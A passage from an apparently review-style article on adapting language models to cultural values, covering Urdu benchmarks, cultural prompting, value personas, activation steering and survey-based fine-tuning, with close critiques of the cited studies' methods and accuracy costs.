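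| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.9 | 14.1 | 6.5 |

In the first column the content stayed the same, so Urdu itself seems to lower scores by five to seven points. The larger losses in the second column suggest that local content lowers scores further, at least for two of the models. The size of that extra loss is hard to estimate because the adapted items were a different set, the models had already done worse on them in English, and the English runs used the original Western wording. To isolate the effect of content, the researchers would have to run the Pakistani versions in English, which they already have in draft.

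Language seems to explain the fall in helpfulness better than cultural adaptation, which Hashmat and colleagues conclude is the main cause. Only about 8% of their test items are adapted, and the gap on the items they only translated is at least 90% as large as the overall gap.

Content could matter more on the honesty test, where about a third of the questions had needed adapting or at first seemed irrelevant to Pakistan. But rewriting a question can change what it tests. In one TruthfulQA question, the clues describe an American named Donald. The right answer is the musician Donald Roeser, and the trap is to answer "Trump". The Pakistani version describes a man named Nusrat, and the right answer is the famous singer Nusrat Fateh Ali Khan, so the obvious answer is now correct. The Pakistani version also gives Khan's birthplace as Lahore, but he came from Faisalabad.

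The paper is unclear about how answers were judged. Its results present GPT-4o-mini as the model under test, but its list of settings names it as a judge. If it was the judge, some of the 14 points may reflect how it grades Urdu. The figures for smaller models make this a serious concern. Qwen2.5-7B has a truthfulness of 5% in English, which is more plausible if it was grading poorly than if it was answering the questions. The multiple-choice version needs no judge, and GPT-4o-mini's score on it still fell from 0.783 to 0.562 in Urdu, so some of the loss is probably real. However, another model's score on that version more than doubled in Urdu, which the researchers attribute to erratic probabilities. Poor translation explains little of the loss. Replacing the edited text with raw machine translation lowered GPT-4o-mini's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 50.6 to 47.8,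 compared with 70.2 in English.

The harmlessness result comes from a classifier that rated fixed responses from the dataset, so it doesn't measure how any assistant behaves. The classifier flagged 74% of the responses as unsafe in English and 89% in Urdu, though most of them differed only in language.

A developer whose model does badly on these tests should therefore suspect its Urdu before its grasp of Pakistani life.

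### Whether ability and alignment rise together

If more capable models automatically fitted cultures better, developers could just wait for the next generation. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested this on nine models from three families: Google's Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion parameters), OLMo 2 from the research institute AI2 (7 to 32 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

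The model was prompted in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese to imagine a researcher interviewing ten citizens about a topic such as divorce, and to summarise what they said. No prompt named a country, so the language was the only clue to the culture. Another model then labelled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. The score is the share in favour among those who took a side, so seven for, one against and two neither gives 7/8. The measure of alignment is the rank correlation between these scores and the survey's.

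They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

alignment = model's baseline + b × self-consistency + c × language ability + noise

Language ability is the model's average score on benchmarks in the language of the prompt. Self-consistency is how closely its answers agree when the same topic comes up again. The equation includes self-consistency because random answers lower any correlation, so a model could appear to become better aligned merely by answering more consistently. Each model has its own baseline so that hundreds of answers by GPT-4o don't count as evidence from hundreds of models. The coefficient c differs by family and language, and a positive value means that the abler models in that family fit speakers of that language better.

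| Family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.29 | no clear link | no clear link |
| OpenAI | no clear link | no clear link | −0.24 | −0.30 |

The researchers suggest that better language skills help a weak model follow the instructions at all, but that beyond some threshold the preferences of developers and raters may matter more. That would fit the pattern, since the Gemma models are the weaker ones.

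But each coefficient rests on only three models, and OpenAI's three show only about two levels of ability in English. By the benchmark figures in the preprint of *Multilingual != Multicultural*, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 60% and the other two both averaged 88%.

The preprint also shows that the OpenAI result is fragile. With an older model labelling the answers, a slightly different regression and no OLMo models, OpenAI's coefficient for English was +0.11, compared with −0.24 in the published version, and the only negative link was in Dutch. A second finding also reversed. When answering in Dutch, five of six models fitted Americans better than local people in the preprint, but none of nine did in the published version. In Portuguese, the number rose from none to all nine. The evidence supports the claim that ability doesn't reliably bring alignment, but it is too weak to show that ability reduces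 it.

### Newer and larger models

More recent studies mostly test knowledge of norms or the handling of local material, and abler models clearly do better on these tests. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) includes scenarios where someone breaks a local norm, and scores models on whether they notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 stayed below 15%. *CultureForest* (2026), another test of cultural norms, found that larger models did better. However, the gap between the best and worst regions did not shrink as models got larger, and letting models reason at length before answering helped little.

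Size helps least in languages a model has barely learned. On the culturally grounded analogies in *ADAGE* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 86% in Japanese, 70% in Arabic and 41% in Amharic, where most models of any size were close to chance. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat an 8-billion-parameter one on Arabic tasks such as detecting hate speech, but the smaller model did better on similar tasks in Bengali. Results also varied by country in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which rated how well answers about child safety fitted four countries. Every model did best for Nigeria, and several had more trouble with Pakistan and India.

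Progress is less steady on survey answers, which are closer to values. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave models some of a real person's answers and checked whether the models' answers to other questions followed human patterns. Of three successive Llama releases, the newest did worst on two of three measures. None of these studies repeats the regression by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, so it is unclear whether its mixed result holds for the models of late 2026.

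### Correlation across models and the effect of tuning

Even a firm correlation across models would not tell a developer what tuning does to one of them. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model differs from its 2-billion-parameter sibling in size and in how Google trained it, and either difference could raise both accuracy and alignment. Tuning starts from a single finished model and changes its parameters to fit a culture. Here is an invented example, with all scores out of 100:

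| Model | Accuracy before | Alignment before | Accuracy after | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 37 | 55 |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 57 | 65 |
| Large | 80 | 70 | 77 | 75 |

Accuracy and alignment are perfectly correlated across the three models, both before and after tuning, yet tuning lowered each model's accuracy by three points. The two can also be uncorrelated across models even when a tuning method doesn't reduce accuracy.

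Correlations across models also depend on which models a researcher includes. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the models that attackers could most easily trick into harmful answers also tended to score worst on culture, with a correlation of −0.74 across ten models. Without the three open-weight models, the correlation shrank to −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven models.

Comparing tuned models with untuned ones comes closer to answering the developer's question. *SimBench* (2025) measured how well models predict the distribution of people's answers. It compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with models tuned to follow instructions. The base models did better on questions that divide people, and the tuned ones on questions where most people agree. This suggests that tuning can improve the fit on some questions and worsen it on others, which an average score would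 not show. But the two groups of models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

The clean test takes one model and gives it the same questions before and after the change, as Dang and colleagues did with Gemma-3-4B.

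## Prompting and activation steering: changing values without retraining

A developer can change the values a model expresses without changing its parameters. The simplest way is to add text to the prompt, such as the name of a country or a description of its people. Activation steering instead alters the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it runs. With either method, a developer can adapt the same model to Denmark in one conversation and Vietnam in the next, and can restore its original behaviour by removing the change. Accuracy can still suffer, because the change also applies when the user asks about subjects unrelated to culture, such as algebra.

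### Naming the country

Cultural prompting can be as short as one sentence telling the model to answer as a person born and living in India. Tao and colleagues tested it on early GPT models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that it improved alignment for more than 70% of countries but left some bias.

In December 2025 Luther and Brown also tested cultural prompting on their eight models, which include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered Hofstede's questionnaire 50 times for each of the six countries and 50 times with no country named. For each model, they added up the gaps between its scores and the countries' scores on all six dimensions. Naming the country reduced this total for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. (The paper reports 31% because it divides by the lower figure.) The paper also reports improvements of 17% for GPT-5 and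 4% for GPT-4.1, which may be slightly too high for the same reason. Llama 3.1 405B's scores moved further away from those of five of the six countries.

The prompts for France moved the models further from it overall, raising their combined distance from 1,310 to 1,489. Every model told to answer as a French person was closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, ended up 209 points from France and 60 from the United States. Some of this may come from the constants in Hofstede's equations, which don't cancel out here.

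How the prompt indicates the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 countries. One prompt gave only the question in the local language. The others said the user came from the country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the survey, with negative numbers meaning that the model moved away. The starting gap was 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

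| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person | Predict a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, but even there it closed only about a fifth of the gap at most. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 under that prompt and got only 0.073 closer to the survey, so much of the movement was in the wrong direction or went too far. The gains came mostly on religion, gender roles and work, and the models did worse on trust in institutions and democracy. The second column is the nearest to ordinary use, in which a user in Amman mentions where they live and asks for advice. There the best model closed about a tenth of the gap. (It isn't obvious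 that a model should change its answer because the user is Jordanian, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on that.)

These gains look small next to those of Daryani and colleagues, whose models got 61% to 71% closer to the real position once the prompt named the country. Much of the difference is probably due to format, because Daryani and colleagues' models stated whole distributions, while Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the full range of human answers. Even the best possible single answer leaves a gap under that comparison.

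Daryani and colleagues' four models predicted some countries' values more accurately than others, with average errors ranging from 0.09 map units for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. The models' answers also tended to be slightly out of date. The survey wave that best matched them was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and adding the year to the prompt made no real difference.

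### Adding survey answers and norms

A developer can also supply evidence about the country's values. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They turned survey questions into statements with a gap, such as "Religion is _ to me", and gave the model two choices to fill it. Before each test statement, they placed five others completed with the majority answer in the target country. For example, a statement about confidence in the government might follow three that express no confidence in the press, the banks and parliament, and two that express complete confidence in the courts and the police.

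The first test compared Llama 3 8B's answers in English with American answers, with each question asked ten times. On 117 of the 237 questions, at least one of the ten answers differed from the American majority. Adding the five examples improved the answers to 73% of those questions and worsened them for 18%. Examples worded like the question helped more than random ones. Across five models and 14 languages, the share of questions with improved answers ranged from 49% to 76%. The multilingual model BLOOMz's answers got worse on 24% to 39% of questions, depending on the language.

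These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. They cover only questions on which the model had made mistakes, so they don't show how many correct answers the examples made wrong. With ten tries per question, some answers would also have improved by chance. Choenni and Shutova note that few users ask survey questions, so the method is useful only if the examples also change what the model says in ordinary conversation, which the study did not test.

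Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, replaced raw survey answers with norms that the model infers from them, a method called Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment (CNCA). The model receives five survey questions on a topic, each with the country's most common answer. It writes a norm for each question, then condenses these into one broader norm. For religion in the United States, one specific norm is that most Americans believe in life after death, and the broad norm is that such beliefs shape how Americans understand the world. Both the specific norms and the broad norm go into the prompt when the model answers new questions on the topic.

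They tried this on three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. All three are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The scores, out of 100, are averages over 18 countries.

| Added to the prompt | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Survey answers as examples | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
| Norms inferred from the topic alone | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
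| Norms inferred from top answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Norms inferred from ranked answers | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |

Norms from the top answers added between 0.44 and 2.69 points. Every prompt, including the one in the first row, already named the country, so this gain is on top of basic cultural prompting. The raw examples lowered the scores of the two smaller models, so Choenni and Shutova's result may not hold everywhere. Ranking all the answers to a question gives the model more information than the top answer alone, but it helped less, partly because the score only measures how close the model comes to the most common answer.

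The evidence is weak for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models make better use of norms. R1-Qwen-14B gained 2.69 points, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, gained 2.30 and ended with the higher score, 68.86.

### Personas built from values

A country's average answer doesn't show how much its people disagree, so Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, started from individual respondents. To predict Ghana's answers, for example, they took one Ghanaian's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turned each into a sentence about that person's values, and had the model answer 35 other survey questions as that person. They then repeated this for many respondents and averaged the results.

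They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten countries. For most pairs of model and country, these value personas predicted the average answer better than either the country's name or personas made from age, sex and education. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality helped only a little more. However, some of the gain comes from overlap between the personas and the questions. For example, a persona that includes the importance of God in someone's life makes it easy to predict how important religion is to them, which is one of the 35 questions.

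The predicted answers were still much less varied than real ones. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature T, which flattens the distribution but also tends to drag the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

Here p(k) is the model's probability for option k, r(k) is that option's number on the scale, and q(k) is the adjusted probability. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. They set T from the human answers to other questions, then choose β to keep the average unchanged.

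Suppose a model gives options 1 to 4 shares of 2%, 8%, 80% and 10%, for an average of 2.98. Raising T to 2 changes the shares to 9%, 17%, 55% and 19%, and the average falls to 2.85. With the correction, the shares become 6%, 14%, 56% and 24%, and the average returns to 2.98. The answers are more varied than they were originally, but if the original average was wrong, the correction does not fix it.

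*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches on the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4. The model had to decide whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The score is the distance between its preferences and those of people in each of 20 countries, so lower is better. The unmodified model scored 0.454. The score was 0.452 with a prompt describing the country's average values, 0.430 with activation steering, and 0.364 when the model answered as six different personas. The researchers' own method, which combines four personas built from survey data, scored 0.346.

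Personas appear to work clearly best, but a check on two other models casts doubt on why. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave their method the profile of a random country, or even the most dissimilar one, Qwen2.5-7B's score worsened by only 0.001 to 0.003, compared with a total improvement of 0.07 to 0.09 from the method. Most of that improvement therefore came from something other than the target country's values. One likely source is averaging, since it makes answers less extreme and this score rewards moderate answers.

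### How activation steering works

Dang and colleagues built their steering vectors from everyday dilemmas. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write scenarios based on the ten questions behind the map, and kept 600 set in family, workplace and legal life. In one, based on a question about the importance of religion, an employee has to support or oppose replacing the company's religious holidays with elective ones. Each dilemma has two options, one for each end of an axis. They used half the dilemmas to build the vectors and half to test them.

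The dilemmas are a fair but imperfect substitute for the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers were significantly related to their dilemma choices for six of the ten values. The relationship was not significant for the other four, which included happiness and national pride.

To make a vector, the researchers ran the model on each dilemma twice, once with the secular option attached and once with the traditional one. At every layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Subtracting one list from the other cancels much of what the two texts share, such as the office and the holidays. Averaging over many dilemmas then leaves mainly what the secular options have in common:

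v = [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + (a₂⁺ − a₂⁻) + … + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)] / n

Here, aᵢ⁺ denotes the activations for dilemma i with the secular option, aᵢ⁻ those with the traditional option, and n the number of dilemmas. The vector for the other axis is made the same way from self-expression and survival options.

The next step is to choose the layers. Dang and colleagues gave each layer a small push in turn and kept the four where it changed the model's choices most. In Qwen-3-4B these were layers 16 to 19 of 36, and in Gemma-3-4B layers 12 to 15 of 34. While the model runs, the software then adds the vector at those layers:

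h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's activations for the text the model is processing, v is the steering vector for that layer, and h′ is the result passed to the next layer. The number α sets the steering strength. An α of zero changes nothing, and a negative α steers the model towards traditional or survival values.

The vector v is not specific to any country. For each model and country, the researchers tested different values of α on held-out dilemmas and kept the one that brought the model closest to the country's real position. They stopped at 0.6 because higher values hardly changed the model's choices and made its text less fluent.

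They also combined the vector with a detailed prompt that gives the model a name and a national profile. One hybrid method adds the original vector while using this prompt, and the other computes a new vector with the prompt already in place. Some of the profiles seem to contain mistakes. They describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", although both populations report high levels of happiness. The happiness scale was probably reversed.

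### What steering costs in accuracy

A prompt that only named the country made a significant difference for just one of the 12 model-country pairs. Both hybrid methods moved the models much further. Averaged over Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, the second hybrid method cut the distance from the country's real position from 3.1 map units to 0.5 for Qwen, from 3.2 to 1.5 for Gemma, and from 2.2 to 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how accuracy changed on 1,000 Global-MMLU questions.

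| Set-up | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.585 | 0.734 | 0.608 |
| Country named in the prompt | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.593 |
| Detailed prompt | 0.598 | 0.719 | 0.562 |
| Vector only | 0.561 | 0.707 | 0.564 |
| First hybrid method | 0.575 | 0.700 | 0.536 |
| Second hybrid method | 0.567 | 0.704 | 0.530 |

Under the second hybrid method, Gemma lost 7.8 points of accuracy, Qwen 3.0 and Llama 1.8. Llama gained 1.3 points with the detailed prompt alone, though a change that small could be noise. Dang and colleagues observe that Gemma, the most steerable model, lost the most. That holds if "steerable" means sensitive, since Gemma's choices reacted most strongly to a push. But Qwen came much closer to the four countries and lost less than half as much accuracy. Gemma lost about 4.6 points for each map unit it moved, and Qwen about 1.1. A large shift in values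 therefore doesn't require a large loss of accuracy, at least on this test.

The detailed prompt alone lowered Gemma's accuracy by 4.6 points, slightly more than the vector alone did. A model prompted to act as Minh from Vietnam may answer a chemistry question as Minh would, or the extra text may simply interfere with its answer. Developers who choose prompting because it seems harmless should still test the model's accuracy.

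The evidence comes from only three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and four countries. The questions were a mix of culturally sensitive, culturally agnostic and general ones, but the results give only a combined score, so they don't show which kinds of question Gemma did worse on. Dang and colleagues note that they did not test open-ended writing, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. The studies of cultural prompting on GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude models measured values but not accuracy, so they cannot show whether larger models have similar losses in accuracy.

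Other ways of steering may do less harm to a model's general abilities. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) kept the model frozen and trained a steering vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses them as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. This makes it easier to adjust one feature without disturbing others. On Gemma-2-2B they found no measurable loss on MMLU, but the benefit of steering varied by country. On questions that named the country, average accuracy rose from 26.2% to 44.0% for Portuguese-speaking countries, but only from 12.6% to 14.0% for Morocco. A plain averaged vector did nearly as well for the Portuguese-speaking countries, at 42.8%.

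Another option is to steer only when necessary. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, intervened only on words whose activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary. This preserved MMLU scores better than adding the same vector everywhere. They used the method to correct dishonest and dismissive answers, and it still needs to be tested on cultural values. In principle it should suit them, since a question about algebra should rarely trigger an intervention.

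### Entanglement between the two axes

A push along one axis of the map also moves the model along the other. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it with a ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means the push affected only the intended axis, and 1 means it moved the model equally far along both. With the vector alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A developer who makes a model more devout for users in India may therefore also make it warier of strangers, since trust is on the other axis. Adding the detailed prompt reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama, but only to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen.

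This partly reflects the real world, since the two axes are also correlated across countries in the survey data (r = 0.474), with more secular societies tending to be more self-expressive. But the models seem to exaggerate the link. If the axes have similar spreads, that correlation means a country one unit further along one axis is on average about half a unit further along the other, and the models moved more than that.

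Entanglement does the most harm when the vector does not point towards the target country. In family, workplace and legal dilemmas, the first hybrid method moved Gemma towards Denmark on the traditional versus secular-rational axis but away from Denmark on the other axis. A larger α would not have solved this, because it strengthens both movements.

### Whether steering changes values or just choices

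A steering vector may change a model's answers without encoding the intended meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then switched the labels, so that A meant "expected", and applied the same vectors. A vector that encoded "expected" should now have favoured A, but in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors for "expected" mainly favoured C, the original label. On another set of questions about social norms, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

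Dang and colleagues' design gives some protection because they built their vectors from the text of the options rather than their letters, and shuffled which option was A and which was B during testing. A second finding by Gao and colleagues is harder to dismiss. When they applied published steering vectors to Llama 2 models, multiple-choice scores and freely written answers could lead to different conclusions about whether the steering had worked. Dang and colleagues inferred each model's values only from its choice between A and B. By that measure, the second hybrid method put Qwen 0.2 map units from Vietnam, but the model might still give a user in Hanoi the same advice as before.

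## Fine-tuning on surveys and written norms

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the model keeps its new cultural values without a special prompt or steering vector. Survey answers are the easiest training material to use. A developer can turn a country's responses into a few hundred question-and-answer pairs and train a small model on them in minutes. The main risk to accuracy is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites abilities the model already had. Researchers have reported MMLU losses ranging from about one point to almost 26 for one 8-billion-parameter model, though much of that range comes from differences in format and scoring.

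### The CultureLLM recipe

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that later researchers have adapted. They chose 50 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, migration and security, and paired each with a culture's average answer. They defined cultures by language, so Jordan and Iraq represent Arabic culture, Mexico and Argentina represent Spanish, and the United States represents English. For example, the Arabic answer to whether men make better political leaders than women is "strongly agree", while the English answer is "disagree".

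Fifty examples are too few to train on reliably, so the researchers had GPT-4 write new versions of each question. GPT-4 first rephrased the whole sentence and then replaced individual words with synonyms. After each step, software compared numerical representations of the old and new sentences' meanings and kept the new sentence only if they were similar enough. Each question yielded ten new versions, 500 in all, and every version kept the original answer. Some errors got past the filter, such as a new version of a question about making one's parents proud that asks about bringing them "vanity". Still, 50 people who compared 100 pairs of old and new questions rated their similarity at 4.6 out of 5.

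Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service, at about $6 per model. They made a separate model for each of nine cultures, and one joint model that was instructed which culture to represent. Their main test used 59 datasets, mostly of online comments, rather than survey questions. The models had to label the content as offensive, hateful, biased or spam. The researchers reasoned that attitudes guide behaviour, so a model with a culture's attitudes should be better at judging what that culture finds offensive. The separate models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, and the joint model beat it by a little over 4%. Training on the 50 original questions alone gave mixed results, and using 1,000 new versions of the questions worked less well than using 500.

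Some of the gain may come from the tuned models answering more often. In some cases GPT-3.5 replied that it could not judge a comment without more context, while the tuned models usually gave a clear verdict. A model gets no credit on a labelling task unless it chooses a label, regardless of its cultural knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested whether survey training caused forgetting, using GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Most of the tuned models did no worse than GPT-3.5, and they often did better on BIG-Bench Hard, which suggests that the training did not cause forgetting.

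### Surveys, encyclopedia articles and etiquette stories

Adilazuarda and colleagues put the recipe through a harder test. They added Greek to the nine cultures and trained a LoRA adapter for each of the ten, instead of a complete model. An adapter adds a correction to a block of the model's weights:

W′ = W + s × B × A

W is the original block of weights, which stays frozen, and s is a fixed scaling factor. B and A are thin tables of numbers, and the rank r is the width of B and the height of A. A 4,096 by 4,096 block has 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, which Adilazuarda and colleagues used, its adapter has 524,288, or about 3% as many.

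They suspected that survey answers alone give a model too little information about how people behave, so they also tried one Wikipedia article per culture and the etiquette stories from NormAd. In one story, set in Britain, Elena texts Tom before visiting and asks when he would like her to leave, and the model has to decide whether this is socially acceptable. The number of stories ranged from 239 for Arabic culture to 27 for Korean.

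They used the 59 datasets from *CultureLLM*, which contain 68,607 texts, as the cultural test, and MMLU as the test of general knowledge. The table gives both F1 scores, out of 100, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the ten adapters. F1 is higher when a model finds more of the cases that belong to a category and puts fewer other cases there.

| Training data | Cultural test | MMLU | Unusable MMLU answers |
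|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00 | 45.38 | 0% |
| Survey | 29.61 | 42.78 | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 35.39 | 26.33 | not reported |
| NormAd | 38.42 | 19.63 | 72.3% |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 31.19 | 49.02 | 0% |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.94 | 50.43 | 0% |
| All of these | 38.21 | 52.61 | 0% |

Survey training slightly lowered Llama's score on the cultural test, and another table in the paper gives an even lower result, 27.98. The untuned model had failed to give a usable label for 21% of the texts, and survey training cut this to 11%. Since the score still fell, the model had become better at following the required format but no better at judging what is offensive. Adding the etiquette stories raised Llama's score by about 11 points. For the other two models, the same combination scored slightly below the untuned version: 40.01 against 40.43 for Gemma-2-9B, and 47.67 against 49.13 for Qwen2.5-7B.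 Any loss of accuracy in those two models would therefore have brought no cultural benefit, at least on this measure.

Adilazuarda and colleagues describe the change in MMLU score after survey training as an improvement, but their table shows an average drop of 2.6 points, with eight of the ten adapters scoring below the untuned model. The drop is small compared with the noise. They ran the survey training twice, once in English and once with the questions translated into each culture's language. Translation changes nothing for the English adapter, so its two scores should have matched, but they were 42.81 and 49.18. Averaging over ten adapters reduces the noise, but a gap of more than six points between supposedly identical set-ups makes a 2.6-point loss hard to interpret.

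### Whether each adapter fits its own culture

If an adapter has captured something about Korea, it should do better on the Korean test than the Turkish or Greek adapter does. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with a cultural distinctiveness score, C-DIST:

C-DIST = (M₁₁/m₁ + M₂₂/m₂ + … + Mₙₙ/mₙ) / n

Mᵢᵢ is the score of culture i's adapter on culture i's test, mᵢ is the best score any adapter gets on that test, and n is the number of cultures. C-DIST is 1 if every culture's adapter gets the best score on its own test. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on the Korean test and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75.

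Llama's C-DIST was 0.76 after survey training and 0.89 after training on the survey and NormAd together. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that stories like NormAd's help a model distinguish between cultures. But C-DIST is a seriously flawed measure of this, because ten identical adapters would tie for first place on every test and score a perfect 1 without distinguishing between cultures at all.

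In the paper's detailed tables, the matching adapter averaged 0.76 of the best score after survey training, and the other nine averaged 0.72. After training on both sources, the averages were 0.88 (slightly below the 0.89 that the paper reports) and 0.80. So about two-thirds of the matching adapter's gain reflects adapters doing better on every culture's test, and its advantage grew only from 0.04 to 0.08. Going by the tables' labels, a culture's own adapter came first on two of the ten tests after survey training (Chinese and Spanish), and only on the Spanish test after training on both sources. The stories made Llama better at the task, but there is little sign that they made the adapters more specific to their own cultures.

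### How unusable answers distort the MMLU scores

Llama's MMLU score falls by almost 26 points after NormAd training, but most of that drop has to do with the grading software. The software looked for the heading "Answer" followed by a letter from A to D, and allowed the model only 25 tokens (words or parts of words) to produce it. If the software found no letter, it recorded an A. After NormAd training, this happened for 72.3% of the questions.

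A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the four letters are correct equally often and the F1 score is an average over them. If Llama had answered the remaining 27.7% of questions as well as before, it would have scored about 25. If it had guessed on them, it would have scored about 18. The actual score was 19.63. Format alone would therefore explain about 20 of the 26 points, while the rest could be lost knowledge or a sign that the questions with usable answers were harder. (The estimate is only approximate. Gemma's 8.07 after the same training is lower than this calculation would give even if every usable answer were wrong.)

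The format broke down because of the training text. Each survey example is a question followed by the same "Answer" heading that the grading software looks for, so the model practices the format it is graded on. The NormAd examples are long entries with a background, a rule, a story and an explanation, and six passes through a small set of them taught Llama to continue in that style. Wikipedia articles contain no questions or answers either, and training on them alone also lowered the score sharply. Adding the survey examples to either source brought unusable answers back to zero.

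This explains the recovery, but not why Llama scored 50.43 after training on the survey and NormAd, five points more than before any tuning. The untuned model had no unusable answers to fix, and etiquette stories are unlikely to have taught it biology or law. More plausibly, the untuned model's score understated what it knew, and tuning brought out more of that knowledge.

The models also differ in robustness. After NormAd training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unusable answers to only 10.1% of MMLU questions. It scored 65.57, compared with about 67 to 68 after any training that included survey answers. The paper gives no MMLU score for the untuned Qwen or Gemma, so how much training reduced their capabilities is unknown.

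### A smaller loss on a similar model

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, also trained adapters on survey-style answers and found much smaller changes. They wrote 594 statements expressing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and achievement. They then combined the statements with different wordings of the instructions to get 16,000 examples, each asking for a rating from 1 to 6.

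For each adapter, they picked one value and set its ratings to 1. For the other nine values, they kept the model's ratings from before training. On new statements about the chosen value, ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each original model and the average for its ten tuned versions.

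| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10 | 65.85 | 80.44 | 80.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.44 | 67.12 | 77.79 | 75.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 | 71.56 | 88.55 | 87.22 |

All six scores fell, by up to 2.25 points. That rules out a collapse, but it is still a cost.

The training also affected judgements outside the survey. Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. Averaged over the seven values with enough posts, the probability of blaming the writer shifted in the expected direction by 5 percentage points for Falcon, 11 for Llama and 19 for Qwen. Training on conformity had no such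 effect on any model. About three-quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules". When the researchers rewrote the statements to describe actions, all three models shifted in the expected direction, but by less than 4 points. The wording of a norm can therefore affect whether a model applies it to new situations, which is a reason not to judge value training by survey scores alone.

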